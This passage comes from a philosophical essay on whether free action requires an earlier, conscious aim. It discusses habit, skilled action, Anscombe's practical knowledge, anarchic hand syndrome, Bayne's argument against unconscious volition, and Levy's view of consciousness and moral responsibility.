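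Strawson's objection threatens Fichte most, because Fichte says that whatever the self is to become, it must make itself become through its concept. He would reply that the free self has no nature before it determines itself, so it has no earlier character to answer for. But that leaves unexplained why the self would choose one thing over another. On Wood's reading, Fichte answers that the self's essential character is a tendency to act of itself, for the sake of doing so, and that this tendency supplies the standard for choosing. That gives the self a reason, but Strawson would raise his objection again because the self did not choose to have the tendency.

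### Where the series could stop

One reply to the regress in its simple form is that the priority condition covers acts like posting a letter, but not forming an aim. Making up one's mind is more like coming to a conclusion. When Ruth looks out of the window and concludes that it is raining, she is responding to evidence, not trying to achieve anything by concluding it. Similarly, she decides to post the letter because of what is good about posting it, and her deciding needs no further purpose. An aim of deciding *to post it* would be peculiar, since someone who has that aim has more or less decided already. People do sometimes aim to make up their minds, as when Ruth sits down on Sunday to settle what to do about her sister, but that aim leaves open which way she will go.

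This seems right about deciding, but it seriously weakens the strict version. Ruth presumably has some control over what she decides. Otherwise she would be no better off than Ryle's man, who cannot help willing to pull the trigger. If her control does not come from an earlier aim, it most plausibly comes from her ability to respond to reasons for and against. Then why can't she control the movement of her hand in the same way? A defender could say that outward acts take time and have to be steered towards a result, which requires some representation of the result. That is true of many acts, but it supports only the representation condition, since the representation could start when the steering does.

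Another reply is that the series of aims has a first member, which needs no earlier aim. Aquinas argues this about willing in the ninth question of the same part of the *Summa*, where he considers a sick man who wants to be healed, thinks about how, and decides to send for a doctor. The man did not always want to be healed, so something must have started him wanting it. If that was earlier deliberation, it needed its own act of will, and this cannot go back forever. So Aquinas concludes that the first movement of the will comes from outside, and ultimately from God. Fichte stops the series at thinking itself, and Sartre at what he calls an original choice of oneself, which gives people their reasons and for which they have no further reason.

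If the beginning is free, as Fichte and Sartre believe, then at least one free act has no aim formed before it, and the claim that every free act needs one is false. If the beginning isn't free, then all later freedom comes from something that was not free. A compatibilist can accept that, because people can act freely on what they come to care about, even though nobody chooses to begin caring about food or company. Fichte could not, since he wanted the self to be its own ground in every respect. Aquinas's view is harder to classify, because he thinks that God moves the will without forcing it.

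Alfred Mele offers a less dramatic way to stop. He distinguishes forming an intention, a momentary mental act that is the same as deciding, from merely acquiring one. In *Effective Intentions* (2009) he describes unlocking his office door in the morning. He intended to unlock it, but because he was in the habit of doing so and nothing was out of the ordinary, he had nothing to decide and acquired the intention without forming it. Had he heard a fight inside, he might have stopped to consider whether to go in or walk away, and then he would have had to form an intention.

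If Mele is right, the regress need not start, because acquiring an intention is not something the agent does. The same point can stop the regress when people do form an intention. Ruth decided at breakfast, perhaps with the aim of making up her mind about the letter. But she may simply have acquired that aim when she saw the letter by her keys, in which case no earlier aim is needed.

The priority condition must then change to require only that people had their aims before acting, not that they formed them beforehand. But having an aim beforehand does little by itself to make an act free. Suppose a hypnotist plants in Ruth the intention to post a letter, and she posts it the next day. She had the aim well before the act and acted because of it, yet most people would hesitate to say she acted freely, particularly if nothing she discovered about the letter could have made her stop. Mele's intention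 to unlock his door seems quite different, although he did no more to form it than Ruth did to form hers. His intention grew out of years of unlocking the door for good reasons, and the sound of a fight would have made him reconsider. Neither of these differences depends on how long he had the intention before turning the key.

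## Can habitual, skilled and absent-minded acts be free?

Mele unlocks his office door each morning without deciding to, so on the strict version of the claim he does not unlock it freely. If the strict version is right, people rarely act freely, because so much of what they do is habitual in this way. William James thought that habit accounted for at least 99 percent of what people do between getting up and going to bed. Bermúdez and Felletti point out in *Introduction* (2021) that even if he overestimated it by half, habit would still be part of nearly everything people do.

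### Habit, skill and idle movement

The philosopher Lieke Asma (2022) gives the example of cycling to work. On the first morning, the commuter has to decide between the bicycle and the metro. By the fifth, she gets on the bicycle without deciding. She also stops at a red light without deciding to, because she already knows what it means. These acts threaten the priority condition, at least if it requires her to form a new aim each time, but not the consciousness condition, since she knows that she is cycling to work. Habit threatens the consciousness condition only when attention wanders. Davidson's cook, for example, who adds spice to a stew to improve its taste, could easily be thinking about something else while doing so.

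Skilled action seems to challenge more of the claim. Hubert Dreyfus argued that experts do not act on a representation of a goal when a performance is going well. Beginners follow rules and keep a target in mind, but experts respond directly to what the situation calls for. Dreyfus called this absorbed coping and thought that reflection tends to spoil it. One of his examples was the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch, who could still make difficult throws that left him no time to think, but often threw wildly when an easy play gave him time. If Dreyfus is right, experts act freely without meeting the representation condition. They would also fail the other three conditions, because they would have no aim to form early, be conscious of or act on.

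According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of the case for Dreyfus's view is that a jazz musician who represented every adjustment as a goal would need a huge number of very specific representations and would have to process them very fast. It may be simpler to explain the playing by trained dispositions and the sounds the musician is responding to. Defenders of representation reply that movement routines can handle the details without the musician representing them, and that the playing still serves goals the musician does represent, such as getting through the solo. This reply seems right about most skilled action. A driver may not represent each small turn of the wheel as a goal, but it would be hard to explain why she took the road to Leeds without mentioning her goal of getting there.

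In the third kind of case, the agent has no larger goal. Kent Bach described "minimal actions" in 1978, such as pacing a room while lost in thought, doodling, or drumming one's fingers during a conversation. Brian O'Shaughnessy went further in *The Will* (1980) and described "sub-intentional acts". For example, a man may suddenly notice that his tongue has been moving in his mouth. Moving his tongue is something he does, unlike the beating of his heart, but O'Shaughnessy held that he had no intention of moving it under any description. If such an act is free, none of the four conditions is necessary for freedom.

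### Searle on intention without a plan

John Searle's *Intentionality* (1983) suggests that pacing and changing gear threaten the claim less than they seem to. Searle distinguished a prior intention, which a person has before acting and might express as "I will do this", from an intention-in-action, which exists only during the act and amounts to "I am doing this". Ruth had a prior intention from breakfast, and an intention-in-action guided her hand to the slot of the postbox.

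Searle held that every action includes an intention-in-action, but that many have no prior intention. A man may get up and start pacing without having thought of doing so. A driver who plans to go to the office will change from second gear to third on the way without having planned the gear change.

Bayne (2024) notes in *Against Unconscious Volition* that an intention-in-action is roughly what others call a volition or a proximal intention. But Searle treats it as part of the act, which consists of the intention-in-action and the movement it causes. A prior intention causes the whole act. An intention-in-action can occur without the movement, as in William James's example of a man who tries to raise his arm and believes he has, not knowing that something is holding it down.

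If Searle is right, the man who starts pacing meets the representation condition, because he represents his pacing as he does it. He does not meet the priority condition if that condition requires a plan. An intention that is part of an act cannot cause the whole act, but it can cause the movement, so the causal condition needs only a small change.

This does not help with O'Shaughnessy's tongue movements. Searle would have to say either that they are not actions or that they contain an intention the man knows nothing about. The only reason to believe in that intention seems to be that the theory requires it.

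### Carrying out an earlier aim

A defender of the claim could reply that the commuter's ride on Friday carries out what she decided on Monday. Markus Schlosser develops this idea furthest, in a chapter of Feltz, Missal and Sims's *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (2020). He defends habitual acts as intentional, rather than as free, against psychologists who reserve "intentional" for consciously controlled behavior. He cites an estimate that only about five percent of what people do is consciously controlled.

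Schlosser proposes that an act is intentional if a conscious intention starts and guides it, or if it is "derivatively intentional". A derivatively intentional act comes from a habit that the person either built up by doing such things with conscious intent, or picked up in some other way, such as by imitation, and later endorsed by consciously forming an intention. The intention must also still be accessible to consciousness, and the person must still be willing to endorse it. So someone who turns right at the same junction every morning does so intentionally, even on days when she doesn't notice the junction. But if an association she has absorbed from her surroundings triggers a goal that she isn't aware of, Schlosser calls the resulting act goal-directed but not intentional.

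*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies Schlosser's account to software agents that learn by trial and error, and compares their behavior to intuitive human action. But Schlosser requires a conscious intention somewhere in a habit's history, and trial-and-error learning does not obviously involve one.

The appeal to an earlier aim works well for Ruth's absent-minded turn off the main road, because she had not yet carried out her decision, but less well for habits that nobody decided to form. In *Habitual agency*, Owens (2017) describes someone who goes for a walk on Monday because the sun is shining, on Tuesday to get away from work, and on Wednesday to escape a family row. By Friday a daily walk has become a habit. Friday's walk repeats the earlier ones but does not carry out the decisions behind them, because each decision was about one day and the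 walker has already acted on it.

Owens contrasts this with a policy, such as deciding to run every lunchtime for one's health. Someone who adopts a policy chooses the whole pattern for a reason, so each run carries out the original decision. If she learned that running was bad for her, it would make no sense to keep running just because that was her policy. The walker's outings don't depend on a single reason, and she might even have gone out one day to please her parents and the next day to defy them.

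The inherited version therefore covers the commuter if she decided on Monday to cycle from then on, but not if she only decided how to travel that day. Schlosser's account can cover both cases, because it only requires her to have cycled with conscious intent before. On that account, though, she inherits a way of behaving rather than an aim.

A habit can also continue to serve an aim that no longer fits the situation. Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, retell the story of Soviet soldiers who landed in Cuba on a secret mission and marched off in perfect formation. The soldiers had deliberately learned to march, and for good reasons, but those reasons did not apply in Cuba. Schlosser could say that they would not have endorsed marching if they had thought about it, so it was not derivatively intentional. Yet marching in formation is hardly a reflex,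 and they would not have been surprised to learn that they were doing it.

### Being able to stop

On a different defence, an unthinking act can be free because the agent could have noticed it and stopped. Pollard's *Habits in Action* (2002) similarly defines habitual action as repeated behaviour that involves no deliberation or trying, but that the agent is responsible for because it is still under their control.

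Pacing does not carry out any earlier aim, but what a person knows and wants can still affect it. Bayne observes that a man pacing the room would stop at once if he saw a venomous snake in the corner, even though he isn't thinking about his legs. In anarchic hand syndrome, by contrast, a brain injury leaves one of a patient's hands grasping at things against the patient's wishes, and the patient may have to hold it down.

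Habits can be slow to respond to what people know. Kalis and Ometto give the example of a woman who runs every morning at nine and reaches for her running shoes the day after badly injuring her knee. She would have stopped if she had remembered the injury, but the time of day triggered her habit first. How far such a lapse counts against a person's control depends on the habit. A basketball player's habits constantly adjust to the other players, while other habits continue regardless of the circumstances, and people sometimes have to struggle to suppress them.

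Very fast acts are harder to defend as free on the ground that the agent could stop. A goalkeeper who has begun to dive for a penalty cannot stop before he lands, although he could have stayed on his feet before he dived, and he chose to play in goal. Anyone who defends the dive as free in this way must therefore appeal to his ability to stop over a longer stretch of behavior, and it is not obvious how long that stretch can be before too many acts count as free.

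An act isn't free just because the agent could stop doing it. Owens says he could perhaps stop biting his nails if he learned that the sight disgusted someone, but that he doesn't bite them intentionally, because he never chose to. He thinks a habitual act is free only if the agent formed the habit through repeated choices and can stop acting on it by judging that it is a bad habit to have.

Owens gives the example of Sarah, who meets an author at a party and has to say what she thought of a chapter she disliked. She thinks "I'm no liar" and tells him the truth. Owens stipulates that she sees nothing good about doing so on this occasion. It will hurt the author, won't improve the book and may damage her career. Owens still thinks she speaks freely, because she would not let her habit of honesty decide for her if she thought honesty had no value.

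This challenges Aquinas's view that people will things only because reason presents them as good. He could reply that Sarah wants to be honest and sees honesty as good, even though she expects nothing good to come of her answer. Owens agrees that she values honesty, but denies that she reasons from its value to what she should say. The disagreement hardly matters for the consciousness condition, since on either view Sarah knows she is aiming to give a truthful answer.

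### Awareness at the edge of attention

Bayne's bolder defence is that people are conscious of what they do in all these cases. He needs this claim because he thinks volitions are always conscious. He distinguishes being conscious of something from attending to it. A man pacing may attend only to the problem on his mind, but Bayne suggests that he still has a background awareness of pacing, much as someone reading may be dimly aware of their chair.

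A novice pianist has to attend to individual fingers, while an expert can think about the phrase. According to Bayne, the expert is still aware of her volitions, but they now cover whole phrases, and her body takes care of the finger movements. In reply to the objection that people often can't remember what they did, Bayne says they may have been aware of it at the time. David Armstrong's long-distance truck driver "comes to" after miles of road that he cannot recall, but that could be a gap in his memory rather than in his awareness.

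Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, also rejects the idea that experts do best when they stop thinking. In *Thought in Action* (2016), she argues that experts often monitor and think about what they are doing, generally without harming their performance. Some experiments seem to contradict her. Sian Beilock and colleagues (2002), for example, asked experienced footballers to dribble a ball around cones. When using their better foot, the players did worse if they had to keep track of which side of the foot last touched the ball than if they had to listen for a particular word. The reverse was true when they used their weaker foot.

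Montero objects that good footballers don't normally keep track of which side of the foot touched the ball, so the experiment may show only that an unfamiliar task disrupts them. The players also had to attend to a means rather than to their aim. A player who doesn't know which part of his foot touched the ball still knows that he is trying to get round the cones. So even if Montero is wrong about attention to technique, the experiment is not evidence that experts lose consciousness of their goals.

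Background awareness does not cover every case. O'Shaughnessy's man is surprised to find that his tongue has been moving, but if he had been aware of it all along, he should not have been surprised. Bayne could reply that the man was aware of it and forgot at once, but that explanation would fit any case. It is also hard to test, because asking people whether they are aware of what their hands are doing makes them aware of it.

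Even where Bayne is right, the awareness he identifies may not satisfy the consciousness condition. The pacing man may be dimly aware that he is pacing without being aware of any goal he is pacing for. The condition requires awareness of his goal, so awareness of pacing meets it only if pacing itself counts as his goal.

### Denying that these acts are fully free

Defenders of the strict version can also accept that these acts don't meet the conditions and so are not fully free. Aquinas said something like this about the man who strokes his beard. This answer works well for tongue movements. The man makes them, but calling them free adds little, since he was unaware of doing anything. Felletti describes a compatible view, on which habitual acts are not intentional but still count as actions because of how it feels to perform them. If every free act is intentional, such acts would not be free.

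The strict version is much less plausible about the commuter, and Owens's example of Sarah makes it look even worse. Suppose another guest, Tom, spends a minute wondering whether to lie and then decides to tell the truth. The strict version would call Tom's answer free and Sarah's not fully free, just because honesty comes more easily to her. Peter Railton, whose view Kalis and Ometto discuss, thinks that the improvising jazz musician and the skilled basketball player exercise agency "in a pure form". That may go too far, but anyone who calls their playing less than fully free has to explain what they would gain by stopping to form an aim.

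### Anscombe on knowing what one is doing

In the defences so far, an aim lies in the agent's past, in the agent's abilities or at the edge of attention. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) offers a different account, based on what agents know about an act while doing it.

Anscombe thought that an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. Kalis and Ometto explain this with a woman who is leaning against a doorbell. If someone asks why she is ringing it and she says that she didn't know she was, she rejects the question. She also rejects it if she says that she knows only because she can hear the bell, or because she has worked out that nobody else is near the door. People who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to observe or infer it.

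When the question "Why?" does apply, the answer usually gives a wider description of what the agent is doing. Ruth is turning off the main road because she is going to the postbox. She is going there to post a letter, and she is posting it because she wants her sister to have the news. The questions stop when Ruth mentions something whose appeal is obvious enough that nobody needs to ask again. If we start from her last answer and ask "How?", we get the same steps in reverse, much like Hartmann's planning backwards. But Anscombe doesn't require Ruth to have gone through the steps before setting out, only to know, as she turns, how turning contributes to her goal.

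Anscombe called this practical knowledge. To show how it differs from ordinary knowledge, she imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the record, but if the basket doesn't match the shopping list, the mistake is in what the man bought. Fichte drew much the same contrast between knowing and acting. Anscombe also took from Aquinas the idea that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". On the reading that Frey (2023) defends, this means that practical knowledge both brings about an intentional action and makes it the action it is.

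Kalis and Ometto apply this to habit. They think philosophers have trouble with habitual action because of two assumptions: that practical reasoning has to come before the act, and that being aware of one's reasons means actively thinking about them. If neither is true, a woman who reaches for her running shoes at nine out of habit does so intentionally, because she knows that she is getting them to go running. When she remembers her injured knee, she will be surprised that she was reaching for her shoes today, but not that she was reaching for them at all.

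Anscombe's question "Why?" also separates two kinds of idle movement. A man asked why he is doodling may answer "no particular reason". Anscombe thought the question still applies to him, just as "How much money have you got?" applies to someone who has none, so his doodling can be intentional. But the man who says he had no idea his tongue was moving rejects the question.

### The carbon copies and the coffee

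Donald Davidson gave the standard objection to practical knowledge in his essay "Intending" (1978). A man presses hard on a page because he wants to make ten legible carbon copies. He doesn't know whether he is succeeding and isn't very confident that he is. But if he is making ten copies, Davidson says, he is certainly making them intentionally. So people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it.

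Some philosophers have replied by weakening Anscombe's view. Ozaltun (2016) mentions one version on which practical knowledge does not have to be true, and another on which agents need only some true beliefs about what they are doing. The writer would meet the second condition, since he rightly believes that he is writing and pressing hard. Another reply is that he can know he is *making* copies without knowing whether all ten will be legible, just as someone can be crossing a road without ever reaching the other side. This seems reasonable if he can check the bottom copy and go over the faint letters, but less convincing if he has only one try and can't look.

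The example is still consistent with the consciousness condition. The writer is fully conscious of his aim, to have ten legible copies. He does not know that he is achieving it, but none of the four conditions requires that knowledge.

Evidence that people misunderstand their own habits is a more serious problem. Michael Brownstein argues that skilled athletes often make up explanations for what they do. Players who catch a ball falling at an increasing speed, for example, may say that it was falling at a constant speed. Kalis and Ometto reply that Anscombe never said people know the physics of what they do. The player needs to know only that she is moving to a particular spot to catch the ball, and nothing in the example suggests that she lacks this knowledge.

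Their reply works less well for coffee drinking. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) reviews research in which habit and tiredness had about the same effect on how much coffee people drank. The coffee drinkers thought tiredness mattered much more, even when researchers paid them for accurate judgements. The review also reports that people with stronger habits felt surer of their intentions and thought goals guided them more, even though their intentions predicted their behaviour less well.

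Suppose one of these people says that she is drinking coffee to wake herself up. She has made no mistake about the physical facts, and she is stating the kind of connection between means and end that she is supposed to know without observation. But if she would have drunk the same cup at the same time when wide awake, it is doubtful that she is drinking it for that reason. Kalis and Ometto say that on Anscombe's view people cannot be wrong about how their own means and ends fit together, because that fit is part of what makes the act what it is. This seems to guarantee the knowledge by definition, even though the research gives some reason to doubt that people have it.

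The evidence still allows for a good deal of practical knowledge. The woman knows that she is drinking coffee, and probably that she made it to drink. She is more likely to be wrong about the larger purposes she gives when someone keeps asking why.

### Asma on understanding what one does

Asma's own proposal depends on those larger purposes. She argues that consciously forming an intention beforehand is neither sufficient nor necessary for people to determine what they do. It isn't sufficient because even a consciously formed intention can cause a movement in the wrong way, as Davidson's climber shows. Her argument that it isn't necessary begins with the commuter. People consciously form intentions when they are uncertain what to do, and she sees no reason why uncertainty on Monday should make Monday's ride more the commuter's own than Friday's.

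A defender of the inherited version can accept that, since the commuter did decide once. Another of Asma's examples is harder to reconcile with that version. She sees that it is raining and takes an umbrella without thinking about it, because it is the obvious thing to do. She never decided to take an umbrella whenever it rains, but she could still have left it behind. She says her freedom depends on whether she was able to deliberate, not on whether she did.

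Asma also considers the idea that conscious reflection makes a decision more personal, because it draws on so much of what a person knows and cares about. Marc Slors holds a view like this, and gives the example of planning a flight, which means combining timetables, appointments and preferences. Asma replies that choosing her usual flavour of ice cream expresses her character too. Reflection helps people who don't yet know what to do and can lead to better decisions, but people can also do the right thing for good reasons without it.

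Asma appeals to the understanding people have while they act, rather than to reflection. Following Anscombe, she thinks people act for a reason by knowing how an act fits into something larger they are doing. A cook, for example, cuts an onion because she is making soup. If the onions are equally good, it makes no difference which one she cuts, so she merely picks one. Choosing between two jobs is a real choice, even for someone with no clear preference, because each job would give her a different kind of life. Asma concludes that people determine more for themselves the better they understand what their acts amount to. Buying a house matters for free will because it shapes the buyer's life, not because buyers usually think about it beforehand.

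Hadisi reaches a similar position in *Autonomy as Practical Understanding*. He holds that practical knowledge and practical understanding come in degrees, and that people are autonomous to the extent that they understand what they are doing.

This account explains why the commuter's ride can be as free on Friday as it was on Monday: she still understands that she is going to work and why. Pacing is only slightly free, because nothing larger depends on it, and tongue movements are not free at all. The account drops the priority condition but keeps a role for consciousness. It also holds that people act because of their aims, without treating the aim as an earlier event that triggers the movement.

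However, understanding an act is not enough to make it free. The clerk who opens the safe for a robber understands his act, and what it means for his life, as well as anyone could. Nor does an addict seem to become freer with every insight into what the drug is doing to her. Insight might help her stop, but if it doesn't, she may simply have a good understanding of something she can't control. Asma's condition is more plausible as a requirement for free action than as an account of what free action is.

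Even if free agency requires consciousness of a goal, whether habitual acts meet that requirement depends on what "conscious" means. Asma argues that intentional acts are conscious because the agent can say directly what she is doing and why, which is close to access consciousness. Ruth wasn't thinking about her letter when she posted it during a phone call, but she could have said what she was doing and why if someone had asked. She meets the requirement if being able to report her aim at once is enough, but the difficulty about habit returns if the aim has to be in her thoughts at the time.

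### Which versions survive

The commuter is a counterexample to the strict version. Its defenders could count all her rides as one long act, like the journey of Aquinas's traveller, but then they would no longer require a separate aim for each thing she does. If they count each ride separately, they have to say that she stops acting freely once she is sure what she wants.

The inherited version explains why many unthinking acts are free, but not all free acts meet its condition. The umbrella, the Friday walk and the pacing may all be free, though none carries out an aim the agent consciously formed earlier.

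The capacity version is consistent with all three kinds of case. The commuter, the musician and the man pacing can all form aims and become conscious of them, and the goalkeeper could do both before he dived. Nail-biting does not refute it, because a free agent must have this capacity but need not be free in everything they do. A counterexample would be someone who acted freely without having been able, at any relevant time, to bring the aim to mind, and none of these people fits that description.

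A stronger requirement than the capacity version may also survive, on which a person who acts freely must have some aim during the act and be able to say what it is. Doodling meets it if drawing for its own sake counts as an aim. Ruth, who carried a letter in her coat for a week and then posted it in mid-conversation, meets it if she could have told a friend, as she posted the letter, that she was posting it to her sister. If she would instead have looked at her empty hand and asked where the letter had gone, she meets only the capacity version, and it is much harder to believe that she posted it freely.

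## Must the aim be conscious?

If a friend stops Ruth at the postbox and asks what she is doing, she can usually say, even if she wasn't thinking about it. That kind of awareness may be all that free action requires. But suppose again that she formed the aim of posting her letter without noticing, and took the longer street home because of it. If the friend asks why she is going that way, she has no answer. A philosopher who rejects the consciousness condition can say she is still carrying out an aim of her own. Bayne thinks there are no unconscious volitions, so on that view whatever sent her down the longer street was not a volition.

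### Bayne's master argument

Bayne argues for this from three premises, in what he calls his master argument:

1. A volition belongs to the agent as a whole, and not just to some part of the agent.
2. Whatever belongs to the agent as a whole must be able to contribute to central coordination.
3. Only conscious representations can contribute to central coordination.

It follows that no volition is unconscious.

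He uses "volition" to mean something that exists only while it is affecting what a person thinks or does. Unlike an intention, a volition can't last through a night's sleep. It may concern a small movement, such as reaching for a cup, or something larger, such as pouring the tea.

The first premise relies on a distinction between people and their parts. A person decides to walk along a beach, but the computations that get her round the boulders happen inside her and are not things she does. Bayne thinks it is self-evident that volitions belong to the person, and someone who believes in unconscious volitions has little reason to disagree. If Ruth's aim belonged only to some part of her brain, it would not help to show that *she* was acting.

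The term "central coordination", or "central coordinating agency", comes from the philosopher Ian Phillips. A representation contributes to it when the agent can bring it to bear on her judgements, intentions and desires. Ruth's aim of posting the letter does this when it leads her to turn down a lift, or when rain makes her compare posting with telephoning. A representation that only determined how wide her fingers should open would not contribute. Bayne uses this test to decide what belongs to the whole agent because the other standard test, consciousness, would assume what he wants to prove.

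The argument may seem to imply, wrongly, that a person's unconscious beliefs aren't her own. Ruth believes that her sister has moved house, and the belief is hers even when she is asleep. But if only conscious representations can contribute to central coordination, the belief can't contribute while she sleeps, so by the second premise it isn't hers then. Bayne can answer that beliefs and intentions contribute indirectly, by giving rise to conscious thoughts, whereas a volition has to contribute directly because it exists only while it is active.

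But a volition might start out unconscious and become conscious later. Halfway down the longer street, Ruth may wonder why she came this way and realise that she is heading for the postbox. She can now weigh the aim and drop it if she likes. Bayne would have to say that her volition began only when she realised this, even though the same goal representation had already kept her walking towards the box for five minutes.

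### A hand with its own goals

In anarchic hand syndrome, a hand acts against the patient's wishes, and patients complain that it "has a mind of its own". The hand may grasp a doorknob, lift a cup of tea that the patient knows is scalding, or seize the steering wheel while the patient is driving. The syndrome can follow damage to the middle of the frontal lobes or to the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain.

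Something in the patient's brain must represent a goal, because the hand brings the cup to their lips rather than merely jerking. Yet patients seem to find out what the hand is doing by watching it, as they would with a stranger. The syndrome therefore looks like a case of unconscious volition.

Bayne agrees that the goal representations are unconscious but denies that they are volitions. Objects such as forks and cups trigger an anarchic hand's movements, whatever the patient believes or intends. He compares these movements to those a surgeon produces by stimulating a patient's motor cortex. In ordinary weakness of will, by contrast, someone who has sworn off sugar may find herself reaching for a doughnut at an office party, but she would hold back if she heard that the doughnut was poisoned or that a box of better ones was on its way. As far as Bayne knows, such news would make no difference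 to an anarchic hand, and the patient would have to sit on the hand to stop it. He concludes that a volition must not only start and guide a movement but also be suitably connected to the rest of what the agent believes and wants.

This seems right, but it supports the first two premises better than the third. The hand's goals are both unconscious and isolated from the patient's other attitudes, and either fact could explain why they are not the patient's own. Suppose a patient felt the urge to lift the cup, but knowing that the tea was scalding had no effect on that urge. It would still be doubtful that she was drinking the tea of her own accord. If instead she couldn't feel the urge, but it disappeared as soon as she learned how hot the tea was, it would be harder to deny that the urge was hers. So an urge's connection to her other attitudes seems to matter more than whether she feels it.

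Patients also know quite well what goal the hand's movements serve. If the consciousness condition required only that people be aware of the goal guiding their movements, a patient who watched the cup rise would meet it. The condition must therefore require awareness of the goal as one's own, which is close to what Anscombe meant by knowledge without observation.

### Does coordination need experience?

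Bayne's evidence that only conscious representations can contribute to central coordination comes from perception. Information that people take in unconsciously can help or hinder their thinking, but they can't use it as a reason for a judgement or a plan. Bayne borrows the philosopher Ned Block's phrase that experience seems to "grease the wheels" of access, and suggests that the same is true of volition. But if experience only makes information easier to use, unconscious representations might still contribute, though less often or less well, whereas Bayne's premise is that they can't contribute at all.

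He also discusses a distracted father, Pete, who has to bring his young son to work one summer day. Preoccupied with his job, Pete leaves the boy asleep in the back of the car, and the boy dies of heat exhaustion. Bayne thinks this supports his premise, since Pete would have gone back if he had remembered. But as Bayne describes the case, Pete's knowledge that his son was in the car produced no active thought of any kind, so the example can't show that such a thought would have had to be conscious to stop him.

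The premise's strength depends on what "conscious" means. If it means access conscious, the premise is almost true by definition, since anything that can contribute to central coordination is already available for reasoning. Bayne sees this and says he means phenomenal consciousness.

On that reading, the premise needs evidence that a representation never reaches central coordination without being felt, and it is hard to see how an experiment could provide it. Researchers rely on what people report, and people can report only what is available to their judgement. If Ruth had an aim she could reason with but did not feel, she would still report it, and the researchers would record it as conscious.

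The perceptual evidence is also about human beings. When he introduces the topic, Bayne allows that even if conscious and unconscious volitions are both possible, volition might have to be conscious in some kinds of mind and unable to be conscious in others. But he concludes that unconscious volitions are impossible. To reach that conclusion from human psychology, he would have to show that only experience could connect an aim to an agent's other attitudes. A philosophical zombie, a creature that functions exactly as people do but has no experiences, would weigh and revise its aims. Someone who thinks zombies are possible must reject Bayne's premise as a claim about all agents, though they could accept it about people.

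A weaker argument avoids these difficulties. It has two premises: a volition belongs to the agent as a whole, and whatever belongs to the agent as a whole must be available to her judgements and other intentions. If both are true, a volition must be access conscious, or nearly so. That would still rule out an aim that Ruth could never have brought to mind, but it wouldn't require her to feel anything.

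### Mele, Rosenthal and Carruthers

Alfred Mele and David Rosenthal both think volitions can be unconscious. Mele says this about what he calls proximal intentions. Rosenthal argues from a general theory of consciousness, on which a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought about being in it. The thought is distinct from the state, so any state could occur without it. He applies this to brain activity that begins before people report deciding to move, and suggests that this activity is a volition that starts unconscious and becomes conscious a moment later.

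Bayne denies that this theory follows from the truism that people are conscious of their conscious states. He cites Ernest Sosa's comparison with smiling, in which people smile their smiles without directing their smiling at a separate thing. Bayne adds that scientific versions of the theory, such as those of Stephen Fleming and Hakwan Lau, explain consciousness by one computational state in the brain monitoring another. Because those states are not the person's own thoughts, he argues, the theory does not lead directly to unconscious volitions. But this reply shows only that such theories leave the question open. If consciousness depends on monitoring, Bayne still needs a reason to think that an unmonitored aim could not affect, and respond to, the person's other wants.

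Some philosophers also find it odd to deny that volitions can be unconscious when most people accept that beliefs, desires and emotions can be. Bayne replies that beliefs and desires are standing states, and that volitions are better compared with events such as judgements, pains and perceptions. He thinks talk of unconscious volition deserves as much suspicion as talk of unconscious pain. This comparison doesn't settle much, because philosophers also disagree about whether pain and perception can be unconscious.

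Peter Carruthers takes nearly the opposite view to Bayne's. He argues that the way the human mind works gives no support for thinking that the will is ever conscious, though he does not say that a conscious will is impossible in principle. With Matt King, he later argued that people are never conscious of their propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is raining or intending to post a letter. They concluded that theories of moral responsibility should stop relying on conscious attitudes. In *A role for consciousness after all*, Neil Levy replies that their evidence need not worry philosophers.

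If King and Carruthers are right, nobody has ever been conscious of an intention, including Ruth when she decided at breakfast to post her letter. A defender of the consciousness condition must either say that nobody acts freely or accept a less demanding kind of consciousness. The second option seems better, because Ruth could still tell her husband that she was going to post a letter and arrange her day around it, even if she learned of her intention only indirectly.

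### Levy on moral significance

Levy approaches consciousness through responsibility rather than volition. In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), he argues that people are responsible for an act only if they are conscious of some of the facts that make it good or bad, though they need not be conscious of all of them. Caruso explains in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2015) that what counts is what the agent believes the facts to be. For example, a man who takes a bag from a widow he thinks is poor can be to blame even if she is rich and had thrown the bag away.

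Levy holds that people are responsible only if the relevant information is guiding what they do and they can retrieve it easily, without anyone asking a leading question. He does not require them to be conscious of every mental state that affects their behaviour, because then nobody would be responsible for anything. In practice, his requirement amounts to access consciousness. Zombies are not a problem for his view, because they would have all the awareness it requires.

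He also treats awareness as necessary but not sufficient for responsibility. In an earlier book, *Hard Luck* (2011), he argued that luck prevents anyone from being responsible for anything. He still thinks the thesis about consciousness is worth defending, partly because people are easier to persuade of it, and accepting it would lead them to blame fewer people unjustly.

Levy explains why awareness matters using global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 and which Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and others turned into a theory of the brain. According to this theory, the mind consists of many specialised systems, and information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely among them, while unconscious information reaches far fewer. When Ruth consciously notices the rain, for example, the systems for planning her route and for remembering where she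 left her umbrella can both use that information. Levy thinks that people need this wide sharing of information to adjust their behaviour flexibly, and that without it they can respond only to cues their habits already cover.

His most dramatic example is Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who got up from his couch on 24 May 1987, put on his shoes and jacket, and drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home. He strangled his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. Parks said he had been sleepwalking. He and many of his relatives had a history of it, and two overnight recordings showed that his sleep was abnormal. The court acquitted him, and Canada's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal.

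Levy explains such behaviour by what he calls action scripts. Someone learning to drive a manual car practises a series of movements until each one triggers the next. Once she has learned the series, she can complete it without consciousness. On this account, Parks could follow the road because driving had made him sensitive to bends and junctions, but he was not aware that his mother-in-law was begging him to stop.

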